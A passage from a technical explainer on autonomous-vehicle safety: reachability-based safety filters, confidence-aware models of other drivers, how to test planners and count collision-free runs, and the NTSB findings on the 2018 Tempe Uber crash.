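| Allowed acceleration (m/s²) | Position after 2 seconds | Position after 3 seconds |
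|---|---|---|
| −6 to 3 | 18 to 36 m ahead | 19 to 59 m ahead |
| −3 to 0 | 24 to 30 m ahead | 32 to 45 m ahead |

The narrower limits free about two thirds of the blocked road. They are also wrong whenever the driver brakes hard.

These are forward reachable sets, which ignore the ego vehicle's ability to respond. The backward reachable tube accounts for that ability, which can make a manoeuvre possible without excluding any of the other road user's actions. In the left turn, the oncoming car travels at 12 metres per second, and the ego vehicle needs two seconds to clear a point 26 metres ahead of the oncoming car. If the oncoming driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared from the start, the car covers 28 metres in that time, so the forward set rules out the turn.

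But suppose the ego vehicle can still stop short of the oncoming lane during the first 0.6 seconds. If the driver accelerates in that time, the ego vehicle stops. If the driver accelerates later, the oncoming car covers at most 24 + 1.4² = 25.96 metres, and the ego vehicle gets clear. The turn is then safe whatever the driver does within the limits, provided the ego vehicle detects the acceleration immediately. If the ego vehicle could stop only during the first half second, the oncoming car could cover 26.25 metres and the turn would not be safe.

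### Collision avoidance as a game

Engineers compute the tube by solving a zero-sum game in which the ego vehicle tries to keep the two cars apart and the other driver tries to make them collide. Real drivers rarely want a collision, but a strategy that works against a hostile driver also works against a careless one who is limited to the same actions.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, write the game as follows:

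min{ ∂V/∂τ + H(x, τ), ℓ(x) − V(x, τ) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

H(x, τ) = max over u_R of min over u_H of ∇V(x, τ) · f(x, u_H, u_R)

- x is the joint state, which contains the relative position and heading of the two cars and their speeds.
- ℓ(x) measures how far the cars are from a collision. It is zero or negative when they collide.
- τ is the time, which runs from −T at the start of the horizon to 0 at its end.
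- V(x, τ) is the smallest value of ℓ in the remaining time if the ego vehicle makes its best moves and the other driver makes the worst ones.
- f gives the rate of change of the joint state when the ego vehicle applies the controls u_R and the other driver applies u_H.
- ∇V shows how V changes with each part of the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the cars move.

In H, the ego vehicle picks the controls that raise V fastest and the other driver picks those that lower it fastest. The computation starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals ℓ because no time is left, and works backwards. The term ℓ − V keeps V from exceeding the current distance. Without it, V would depend only on the distance at the end of the horizon, and the calculation would miss an earlier collision. The tube consists of all states where V is zero or less.

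A case with one lane and no steering has a simple solution. Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car, the ego vehicle is the faster of the two, and both can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. If the horizon is long enough for both to stop, then

V = gap − (v_E² − v_L²)/12

where v_E is the ego vehicle's speed and v_L is the speed of the car ahead. At 20 and 15 metres per second, V reaches zero at a gap of 14.6 metres.

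At these speeds, the closing gap lowers V at 5 metres per second, full braking by the car ahead lowers it at 15, and full braking by the ego vehicle raises it at 20. V therefore stays constant when both vehicles brake fully, and falls at 20 metres per second if only the car ahead does.

The edge of the tube depends on the braking limit and the time horizon that the engineer chooses. Assuming that the car ahead never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared moves the edge from 14.6 metres to 4.2. Shortening the horizon to two seconds instead moves it to 10 metres, because the gap continues to close after that. A vehicle following at 12 metres would then be outside the computed tube but still unable to avoid a crash if the car ahead braked fully to a stop.

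### How a safety filter uses the tube

A safety filter looks up V for the current state many times a second. Whenever V is positive, the planner controls the vehicle. When V falls to zero, the filter replaces the planner's command with the controls that achieve the maximum in H, which means full braking in the following example.

The filter does not depend on how the planner works. Tian and colleagues tested their filter with a planner that always assumed the other driver would give way. They kept this mistaken assumption because no planner is perfect.

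The equation takes too long to solve on the road, so engineers compute V in advance and store it in a table. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* cites about 70 hours of computing for a version with seven state variables. The studies below use five to describe two cars. With more cars nearby, the filter has to check each pair separately.

### Fixed rules and driving modes

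Engineers can limit the worst case with fixed rules of reasonable behaviour. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017, derives safe distances by assuming that other drivers brake and accelerate within stated limits. Set-based prediction, which Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed, computes forward sets but can leave out movements that the road layout or traffic rules forbid. An auditor can read and check such rules, but they apply even to a driver who is visibly breaking them unless the engineer adds a way to drop a broken rule.

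A human model can set different limits for each driver. In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) sorted forecast movements into six driving modes: slowing, driving steadily, accelerating, turning left, turning right and circling a roundabout. For each mode, they drew a rectangle around the accelerations and turning rates in the data and computed a reachable tube for the actions inside it. They computed a seventh tube for all the actions the car could physically take.

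On the road, a neural network forecasts the other car's path, and the ego vehicle looks up the tube for the matching mode. If the forecast actions lie outside all six rectangles, it uses the full tube.

The rectangles overlap, so an action can belong to several modes. When it does, Li and colleagues give each mode a probability proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance from the action to the nearest edge of that mode's rectangle. An action 0.1 from the edge of one rectangle and 0.4 from the edge of another therefore has an 80 percent probability of belonging to the first. The weighting seems backwards, because an action close to the edge is a less typical example of the mode.

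The researchers multiply the probability of the forecast path by the probability of the mode to get the probability that the filter keeps the cars safe. If these are 90 and 80 percent, the result is 72 percent, which is far too low for a safeguard. This calculation also relies on the network's own estimate of how likely its forecast is, which may be wrong in the cases where the filter matters.

The simulations covered three encounters at a T-intersection and three at a roundabout, each with 10 or 20 starting positions. The cars came within half a metre of each other 32 times without a filter, twice with the mode tubes and once with the full tube. These counts are trials according to the paper's table but time steps according to its text. In five of the six encounters, the ego vehicle deviated up to 37 percent less from its planned path with the mode tubes than with the full tube. In the sixth,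 the filter steered it to the edge of the road, where a separate filter for curbs took over and pushed it further off course.

The simulated driver always followed the forecast exactly, so these results show how much a correct prediction can improve efficiency, but not what happens when the prediction is wrong. Tian and colleagues object that the method relies on its forecasts without checking them and cannot detect their errors.

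### Leaders, followers and confidence

Tian and colleagues made the limits depend on how well a human model fits the driver. Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which the leader plans first and expects the other player to adapt, and the follower adapts to the leader's plan. In the left turn, an oncoming driver acting as the follower would brake when the ego vehicle starts to turn, while one acting as the leader would drive on and expect the ego vehicle to wait.

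Both roles use a Boltzmann model over whole two-second sequences of controls:

Follower: P(u_H | x, u_R) ∝ exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R))

Leader: P(u_H | x) ∝ exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R*(x, u_H)))

R_H is the driver's total reward. Its weights for speed, comfort, staying on the path, progress and avoiding collisions are learned from recorded driving. The follower takes the ego vehicle's plan u_R as given. The leader's reward uses u_R*, the ego vehicle's best response to what the leader does.

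The planner keeps a joint belief over the two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20) and updates it from the last two seconds of movement. It averages the forecasts over this belief and removes every sequence with a probability of 0.001 or less. The lowest and highest accelerations and turning rates in the remaining sequences become the limits for the game. The filter then looks up the tube for those limits in a precomputed collection.

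For example, suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and consider ten constant accelerations from −6 to 3 metres per second squared, in steps of 1. The driver is a follower who would ideally brake at 1.5 metres per second squared to make room, with a reward of −2(a + 1.5)² for acceleration a. The planner divides its belief between β = 0.1 and β = 1.

| Belief in β = 0.1 | Accelerations kept (m/s²) | Position after 2 seconds |
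|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3 to 0 | 24 to 30 m ahead |
| 3% | −4 to 1 | 22 to 32 m ahead |
| 10% | −5 to 2 | 20 to 34 m ahead |
| 25% | −6 to 3 | 18 to 36 m ahead |

The planner can therefore use the narrow range only when it is nearly certain of its model, and a modest loss of confidence restores the full range. If a driver fits neither role, the belief moves to β = 0.1 for both, the forecast becomes almost uniform, and the filter returns to the full tube.

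This return depends on settings that an engineer has to check. As with likely-action sets, the threshold must not rule out every sequence in a uniform forecast, so with a threshold of 0.001 the planner has to sample fewer than 1,000 sequences. The sampled sequences also have to include the hardest braking and sharpest turns the car can manage. β = 0.1 gives an almost uniform forecast only if the differences in reward are small enough.

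### What the simulations found

Tian and colleagues simulated a roundabout merge and a highway lane change. The other driver either played the game well, played it with random errors, or ignored the game and kept the same controls, as a distracted driver might. They ran 20 interactions for each combination and compared the full tube with the one that used the human model.

| Scene | Other driver | Overrides, full tube | Overrides, with human model | Gain in ego vehicle's reward |
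|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway | Unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

Neither filter allowed a collision. With modelled drivers, the filter using the smaller tube left the planner in control far more of the time than the filter using the full tube, but with unmodelled drivers it intervened almost as often.

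The unit of the override figures is unclear. The paper defines them as the average number of time steps in which the filter was in control, but describes the drop from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20 percent fewer activations. If the figures are counts, the drop is about 80 percent. The 20 percent figure makes sense if they are percentages of time steps and the researchers subtracted one from the other, which gives 18.6 points. Either way, the filter with the human model was in control about a fifth as much.

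Two further tests each removed one part of the method. Without β, the filter inferred the driver's role and relied on it completely. Against unmodelled drivers in the roundabout, its override figure was only 11.3, and its collision figure rose from zero to 25. The definition of the collision figure suggests a count of interactions, but the paper reports it as a percentage. If this test also used 20 interactions, 25 percent means five collisions.

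The other version kept β but used a model in which people ignore the ego vehicle. It had no collisions with modelled drivers, but its override figure was 24.7, slightly above the 23.3 for the full tube. Whenever a driver made room, the model could not account for it, so confidence fell and the filter took over. Confidence estimation kept the vehicle safe when the model was wrong, but the vehicle needed a model of interaction to benefit from cooperative drivers.

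The evidence on safety is limited. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent. The modelled drivers also behaved according to the same game that the filter used to interpret them, which is the best case for the method.

The researchers then replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the ego vehicle. They compared each tube with the smallest one their approach could produce, computed from the most extreme controls the other driver actually used in the next two seconds. The tube with the human model was much closer to this minimum than the full tube was. Real drivers entered it in fewer interactions than they entered the full tube, but they still entered it in some, and they were less cautious than even the minimum tube would require.

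Tian and colleagues' tube was larger on average than the minimum, which they take as a good sign for safety. But a tube with a larger area can still leave out a dangerous state, for example if its limits are too wide for acceleration and too narrow for turning. A replay also cannot show how the other driver would have reacted to an override.

### Worst-case tracking and probable people

Fisac and colleagues instead predicted the person's motion with probabilities and applied worst-case analysis to the drone's own motion. An engineer can measure a vehicle's limits and the wind it has to withstand much more reliably than a stranger's intentions.

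Planners usually work with a simplified model of the vehicle. The planner here treated the drone as a point that could change its velocity instantly, but the real drone has to tilt first, so it drifts from the planned path. The FaSTrack method solves a reachability game in advance to find the largest possible drift and a controller that keeps the drone within it. This gives a box around each planned position that is certain to contain the drone if the assumed limits hold.

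The planner then adds up the probabilities of all the positions where the person could collide with a drone somewhere in the box. The drone has to stay out of a 0.3-metre square centred on the person. If the box measured 0.2 metres along each side, the planner would add up the person's probability over a 0.5-metre square around each planned position. This can overestimate the risk at that moment, because the drone will not always be at the worst place in its box.

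Over a whole plan, the estimate is too low because, as noted earlier, the planner uses only the largest risk at any single time step:

P(collision at any time) ≥ max over τ of P(collision at τ)

The total risk of a collision during a plan is at least as large as the risk at any single step, and it can be larger. Suppose a plan has risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 percent at three successive steps. If every movement of the person that causes a collision at the second or third step also causes one at the first, the total is 0.9 percent. If different movements cause the collisions at each step, the total is 2.1 percent. The planner uses 0.9 percent in both cases, so it accepts the plan under its 1 percent limit.

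Fisac and colleagues rejected the usual alternative of treating time steps as independent, because a person who is in the way at one moment is likely to be there at the next. If a person has a 1 percent chance of standing in the path for a whole second, a planner that checks ten times in that second and assumes independence computes a 9.6 percent chance of collision. They rely on replanning to make up for the remaining optimism, but for a car, replanning fails inside the backward reachable tube, where there may be no safe plan left.

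The highway method makes the opposite choice and assumes independence:

P(collision) = 1 − Π(1 − p_k)

where p_k is the risk at step k. With a risk of 1.1 percent at each of five steps, this gives 5.4 percent, and the drone's formula gives 1.1 percent. The true figure can be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.5 percent, so an engineer cannot carry a risk limit over from one formula to the other. A planner that forecasts by sampling whole paths can avoid both errors by counting the share of samples that hit the ego vehicle at any time.

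### Checking the worst case first

The highway method first checks whether the other car is inside the backward set. If the car is outside, the method reports no risk without computing a prediction. If the car is inside, the method computes the confidence-aware forecast described earlier and raises an alarm when the collision probability exceeds 5 percent.

In one simulated cut-in, the ego vehicle drove at 30 metres per second and the other car at 28. The other car never entered the backward set, so the method never needed the forecast. In the simulated crash described earlier, the other car drove at 25 metres per second. Two seconds into the simulation, it was inside the set and the estimated risk was still below 5 percent. The estimate then rose above the limit and stayed there until the crash at about 5 seconds.

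Looking up the set takes a few milliseconds, while the forecast takes 30 to 50 milliseconds on an advanced graphics processor, so the check saves computation and power in ordinary traffic. It also prevents false alarms when the forecast overstates the risk from a car that the ego vehicle could certainly avoid.

The method's drawback is that it uses probabilities only once the worst-case guarantee no longer holds, so an ego vehicle that waits for the risk to reach 5 percent may have no manoeuvre left that is certain to work. The paper covers only how to detect risk and leaves the response to other software. Its stored table also assumes that both cars are travelling at 20 to 40 metres per second. An engineer would need another table for a stopped car, or a rule that treats anything outside the table as unsafe.

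### Learning the limits while driving

An engineer can also set the limits from what a driver has done so far, without a model of rewards or roles. The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a very small set of accelerations, 0.2 metres per second squared either way along the road and 0.1 sideways. Whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside the set, the planner enlarges the set just enough to include it. The planner then computes a forward reachable set from the learned actions.

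The planner prepares two four-second plans that share their first 0.4 seconds. The main plan avoids the position the other car will reach if it keeps its current velocity. The contingency plan avoids the other car's whole reachable set. The ego vehicle can therefore aim for an efficient path as long as a safer one branches off from it.

The researchers tested this on a recorded highway scene in which a car changes lanes, pauses and then suddenly cuts in. They ran the scene 33 times for each planner, varying the starting distance.

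| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecast in both plans | 27% | 0.3 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Fixed limits of ±3 m/s² in contingency plan | 0% | 6.5 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Learned limits in a single plan | 0% | 5.6 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Learned limits in contingency plan | 0% | 1.5 m | 19.3 m/s |

The learned limits made the vehicle faster only when combined with a second plan. The planner that applied them to a single plan was the slowest of the four, although it also used different optimisation software.

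The guarantee holds only while the other driver's behaviour stays inside the learned set. For a car that has cruised steadily at 15 metres per second, the initial limits imply that it will travel between 29.6 and 30.4 metres in the next two seconds. If the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it will travel only 18 metres. The set grows as soon as the planner observes the braking, but the ego vehicle may already be too close. For a fixed planning horizon, the proof also requires the time between updates to be longer than the horizon, so it does not cover the moments just before a driver does something new.

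Yang and colleagues point out that an engineer can include the worst-case actions in the initial set. But the set never shrinks, so the planner would then keep the full worst case for every driver and have nothing to learn. For the same reason, one swerve or bad measurement keeps the ego vehicle cautious for as long as it tracks that car. In a test with occasional very large measurement errors, the vehicle had no collisions, but its mean speed fell to 14.6 metres per second.

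Another option is a belief-space filter, which makes the planner's belief part of the joint state in the game, much as Bansal and colleagues did for forward sets. This lets the filter account for what the ego vehicle will learn in the next half second, whereas Tian and colleagues' filter holds the limits fixed for the whole horizon. Size is again the obstacle, because a table for two cars, two roles and three values of β would have 10 billion entries even with ten grid points per variable.

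### Using the tube inside the planner

A filter that waits until V reaches zero can interrupt the planner abruptly, and a planner that takes no account of the filter will keep running into it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DualShield*, use the value function twice to reduce both problems. Their planner starts with random sequences of controls and refines them over many steps, and a penalty for negative V steers it away from plans that enter the tube. A filter then makes the smallest change to the chosen command that satisfies

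dV/dt ≥ −α(V)

for the worst allowed action of the other driver. The function α is zero when V is zero and rises with V, so the condition limits how fast the ego vehicle may approach the tube.

Suppose α(V) equals V per second. At a gap of 20 metres, V is 5.4 metres and may fall at no more than 5.4 metres per second. If the car ahead might brake fully, the ego vehicle has to brake at 4.4 metres per second squared or more. A switching filter would do nothing until the gap reached 14.6 metres and would then brake at 6 metres per second squared. The newer filter is smoother, but it starts to act earlier, at a gap of about 35 metres.

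The researchers simulated a U-turn in front of two oncoming cars at quarter scale. Each oncoming driver yielded, ignored the ego vehicle or accelerated as hard as possible to keep it out. DualShield completed every turn in 100 trials without a collision, taking 4.7 seconds on average. A similar planner that only penalised short distances collided in 10 percent of trials. A third planner used the same value function to discard unsafe plans and to trigger a switching filter. It had no collisions but completed only 80 percent of the turns and took 7.4 seconds on average.

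The hostile drivers stayed within the actions that the value function allowed for, so the trials did not test what happens outside them. Each planning step took 0.78 seconds to compute, but the controls were 0.1 seconds apart, so the software was too slow for real driving. The filter can also violate its own condition, at a heavy penalty, so that it always returns a command, but a command returned this way has no guarantee. This may be necessary between two cars, where braking could satisfy the condition for one and violate it for the other.

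### What remains guaranteed

If a filter excludes an action, its guarantee that the ego vehicle can avoid a collision holds only if the other driver does not take that action. In one example, a filter that assumes the car ahead will not brake harder than 3 metres per second squared lets the gap shrink to 4.2 metres before it intervenes. If the car ahead then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle hits it 0.8 seconds later at a relative speed of 5 metres per second, even if the ego vehicle brakes fully from the same instant.

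The probability of the excluded actions does not put a reliable limit on this risk, because it comes from the same human model that may be wrong. The threshold also applies to each sequence of controls separately. If 300 sequences each have a probability of 0.09 percent, a threshold of 0.1 percent removes them all, although together they account for 27 percent of the probability. Many of them may still fall within the limits that the filter keeps, but the threshold does not guarantee that they do.

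Returning to the full tube when confidence falls makes the filter cautious again, but the ego vehicle may already be too close to avoid a collision. Suppose it is 8 metres behind the slower car when that car's driver brakes hard. The ego vehicle was well outside the small tube, but it is deep inside the full one as soon as the filter switches. Even with full braking, which is still the best response, the cars collide after 1.6 seconds. Faster detection helps only if the ego vehicle is still outside the full tube when the other driver does something unexpected.

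The full tube does not depend on what the driver wants, but it still assumes accurate measurements of both cars, a correct model of how they move and an immediate response. It also covers only the chosen horizon and one other road user at a time.

An engineer can therefore use the smaller tube while the ego vehicle can still abandon the left turn, and require the vehicle to be outside the full tube before it enters the oncoming lane. In heavy traffic, the vehicle will wait longer and may miss gaps that a human driver would take.

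## Testing the system and learning from failures on the road

An engineer cannot judge a planner by its collisions alone, because an ego vehicle that never turns left will never hit an oncoming driver while turning. Almost every setting described so far trades delay against risk, so a fair test compares planners at the same delay or the same collision rate. Suppose one planner infers β, waits 9 seconds on average before a left turn and has no collisions, while another with a fixed β waits 6 seconds on average and collides in 2 percent of turns. The engineer should lower the second planner's β until it also waits 9 seconds. If it then has no collisions either, inferring β has shown no advantage over a more cautious fixed β.

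### What to measure

Each of these measures can improve for the wrong reason, so an engineer needs several of them.

| Measure | What it tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and smallest distances | Harm and near-misses | Collisions are too rare to separate planners in a small test |
| Overrides | How often the safety filter has to step in | They fall if the filter wrongly excludes dangerous actions |
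| Travel time and completed trips | The cost of caution | They improve when the vehicle takes more risks |
| Detection delay | How long the planner relies on a failing model | An average hides the late detections |
| False alarms | Needless caution around ordinary drivers | A rate per car understates the total in heavy traffic |
| Coverage | How often people stay inside the predicted region | Easy encounters can make up for misses in dangerous ones |

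Against unmodelled drivers, for example, Tian and colleagues' filter without β had both fewer overrides and more collisions than the full version.

Detection delay matters only relative to the last moment the ego vehicle can still avoid a crash. In the left turn, suppose the vehicle can still stop short of the oncoming lane for the first 0.6 seconds. One detector always takes 0.5 seconds. Another takes 0.1 seconds in 80 percent of cases and 1.5 seconds in the rest. The second has a shorter average delay, 0.38 seconds, but is too late in one case out of five.

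### Whom to test against

Simulated drivers should include some who follow the planner's human model, some who follow it with random errors, and some whose behaviour the model cannot represent. The engineer checks that the forecasts stay sharp and the vehicle keeps moving around the modelled drivers. The forecasts should widen around the noisy drivers, but not so much that traffic stops. The ego vehicle may be slow around drivers outside the model, but it must still avoid a crash. Someone other than the author of the goal list should invent the drivers outside the model, because the author is likely to overlook the same goals again.

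Unmodelled drivers need their own tests because a random sample contains few of them. Suppose one driver in 200 is outside the model, and the ego vehicle collides with 10 percent of these drivers and nobody else. The overall collision rate is then one in 2,000. An engineer who samples drivers at random needs about 6,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collision, but only 29 runs if every simulated driver is outside the model. To convert the result into a collision rate for the road, the engineer still has to estimate how common such drivers are.

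Recorded traffic shows how real drivers behaved, but when it is replayed, those drivers cannot react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the car in the recording waited at the line while an oncoming driver went through the intersection. If the planner under test turns instead, the recorded driver keeps going and hits the ego vehicle. This is counted as a collision, although the real driver might have braked.

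The opposite error is harder to notice. If the oncoming driver braked because the recorded car was turning, that driver will brake in the replay even when the ego vehicle stays at the line. A planner that expects everyone to give way will then seem to predict people well. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) warn in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* that researchers overwhelmingly evaluate interactive predictors on replays, and that such predictors may overestimate how much a robot can influence people.

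Replays are still useful for measuring forecast errors, coverage and false alarms, as long as the ego vehicle stays close to what the recorded car did. Testing the planner's decisions requires simulated people who react, but they react only as programmed. If the simulator and the planner share a human model, the test cannot reveal that the model is wrong. Human participants in a driving simulator or on a closed track avoid this problem, but they are few and know they are in a test.

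A few selected scenes can show that a method works in some cases. But tuning a setting on those same scenes, as Nakamura and Bansal did for covariance scaling, makes a good result easier to get by chance. Suppose a planner collides in 10 percent of runs on average, whatever its threshold. It has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 runs without a collision. An engineer who tries ten thresholds, each on 20 new runs, has a 73 percent chance of finding at least one with no collisions. The engineer should choose every setting using one group of scenes, then test once on scenes from other drives and preferably other cities.

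### How many clean runs are enough

If each run ends in a collision with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest collision rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a collision | Highest collision rate still possible |
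|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The 100 collision-free trials of DualShield are therefore consistent with a collision rate as high as about one in 33 encounters. A single collision raises the number of runs needed to establish a 1 percent limit on that rate from 299 to 473.

These limits apply only to the kind of encounter the engineer sampled. Running one recorded scene with different starting distances, whether 33 times or many more, provides little evidence about other scenes. A software update also weakens the earlier evidence, because the failure-free runs tested the old version.

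Cruise reported one crash like the one in June 2022 in over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could have been as high as one in 26,000. To show with the same confidence that its updated software had a rate below one in 123,560, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without such a crash. Those turns would still be weak evidence about how the software handles speeding drivers in a turn lane, since most would not include one. Simulating the situation many times with different speeds and timing gives more information about the fix.

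### Prediction errors that change the plan

Engineers often score a predictor by its average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. This metric weights errors only by their size, so a 30-metre error for a car on a distant street counts for more than a 12-metre error for the oncoming car, although only the second can cause a crash.

Nakamura and colleagues instead measure regret, which compares the ego vehicle's plan with the best plan it could have chosen had it known what everyone else would do:

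Regret = max over a of P(a | h) − P(a_taken | h)

P(a | h) = exp(R(a, h)) / Σ exp(R(a′, h))

Here a is a plan the ego vehicle could have followed, h is what the other people actually did, and R is the planner's reward for that plan. The second line is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to the ego vehicle. A scene's score is the sum of the regrets at each moment the vehicle replanned.

Suppose the ego vehicle can wait, creep forward or turn. In one encounter, it turns because it predicts that the oncoming driver will brake, but the driver accelerates and hits it. Given that the driver accelerated, the reward is −1 for waiting, −2 for creeping and −10 for turning. In a second encounter, the vehicle waits because it predicts that the driver will accelerate, but the driver brakes. Given that the driver braked, the reward is 0 for turning, −1 for creeping and −1.5 for waiting.

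| Encounter | Prediction error after 2 seconds | Reward lost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned and crashed | 12 m | 9 | 0.73 |
| Waited needlessly | 12 m | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Misjudged a distant car but chose the best plan | 30 m | 0 | 0 |

Lost reward alone, the usual definition of regret, would also rank these encounters correctly. Nakamura and colleagues use probabilities because some planners have no explicit reward, and because the same loss of reward may mean different things in different scenes. In one of their scenes, the robot car wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will move off, and collides. In another, it swerves aggressively to avoid nearby traffic. The losses of reward are almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7, but the probability-based regrets are 0.56 and 0.34, which ranks the collision as worse.

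The formula does not guarantee such a ranking. A loss of 11.4 makes the chosen plan about 90,000 times less likely than the best one, so its probability is practically zero. The values 0.56 and 0.34 are therefore almost exactly the probabilities of the best plan in each scene. They depend on how clearly the best plan stood out from the alternatives, and hardly at all on how bad the chosen plan was.

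This brings back the duplicates problem. If the engineer in the left-turn example replaces "wait" with five slightly different ways of waiting, each with a reward of −1, the regret for the crash falls from 0.73 to 0.19, well below the regret for the needless wait. Merging near-identical plans before the calculation would help. An engineer should still examine every collision, whatever its regret.

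### Does regret find the right scenes?

Nakamura and colleagues tested the regret measure on 96 simulated driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, with other vehicles that could react. They selected the 20 worst scenes by regret and the 20 worst by displacement error, and the two sets overlapped by only 35 percent. Two random selections of 20 scenes would overlap by about 21 percent, so displacement error was not much better than chance at finding the failures found using regret. The scenes with the highest displacement error tended to be crowded or to contain one badly predicted vehicle. In one, the predictor kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

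The reward-based and probability-based versions of regret overlapped by 95 percent, so the choice between them made little difference here. An earlier method, which checks whether the reward obtained was unusually low compared with the planner's expected rewards, flagged every scene as a failure. The researchers suspect that the predictor, trained on real traffic, predicted simulated drivers so poorly that the expected rewards were meaningless.

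They also tried the probability version on a small wheeled robot whose planner had no reward function. The regret was 0.31 when a wrong forecast brought the robot unexpectedly close to a person, 0.05 when the forecast was wrong but harmless, and 0.08 when the forecast was right.

Engineers can retrain the predictor on the high-regret scenes. The researchers set aside 20 scenes for testing, three of them with high regret, and retrained the predictor on different selections from the other 76. The table gives the results on the three high-regret test scenes.

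| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the high-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65 percent and regret by 53 percent. Retraining on the randomly selected scenes reduced regret by just as much, but it reduced the collision cost less. Using all 76 scenes cut the collision cost by 89 percent. Selecting scenes therefore saves training time, but training on all of them is better when there is time to do so.

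Three test scenes and three training runs per selection are too few for firm conclusions. The original predictor had done badly in those three scenes by definition, so almost any change might have looked like an improvement. The random selection is therefore a better comparison than the original predictor. In the 17 low-regret scenes, retraining on high-regret data made little difference.

The experiment also supports testing the predictor and planner together. More accurate forecasts were associated with better driving in the high-regret scenes but not in the others. An engineer who focused on average forecast accuracy could therefore spend a long time fixing errors that never affect how the vehicle drives.

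### The Tempe crash

Investigators rarely publish enough detail to trace a wrong prediction moment by moment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published that much detail about a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. An Uber test car was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car hit and killed her at 39 mph.

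The software assigned each detected object to a class and predicted its path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
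| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the left lane or staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software could sometimes predict a crossing from an object's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman crossing the road as one, so her goal of crossing was missing from the hypothesis space for every class it assigned her.

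By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her required harder braking than the software allowed. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. Afterwards, it still could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

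A confidence estimate could have helped, because the woman kept moving sideways while the software predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. But the software would have had to keep that estimate each time it reclassified her. If it had discarded its belief over β along with her earlier positions, the belief would have returned to its prior every time. Repeated reclassification is also a warning, since it shows that no class fits for long.

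The car had enough time to act on such a warning. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away and, within Uber's braking limits, could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.5 seconds, it was 28 metres away and could no longer have stopped in time within those limits.

A separate safeguard might have worked even without better predictions of her intentions. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and steady walking in a straight line, but the variations make it a better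 test than replaying only the recorded path.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The company also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving and put a second operator in each car. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result covers one scene that the developers already knew, so it does not show how the software would handle other people crossing unexpectedly.

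Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents recorded in automated mode across all its test locations involved a car hitting a pedestrian. If only a few of the trips included someone crossing mid-block at night, this record is weak evidence that the system could handle that situation safely.

### Wrong predictions in recall reports

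Driverless car companies also describe failures in their own recall reports, which are much shorter than an NTSB investigation.

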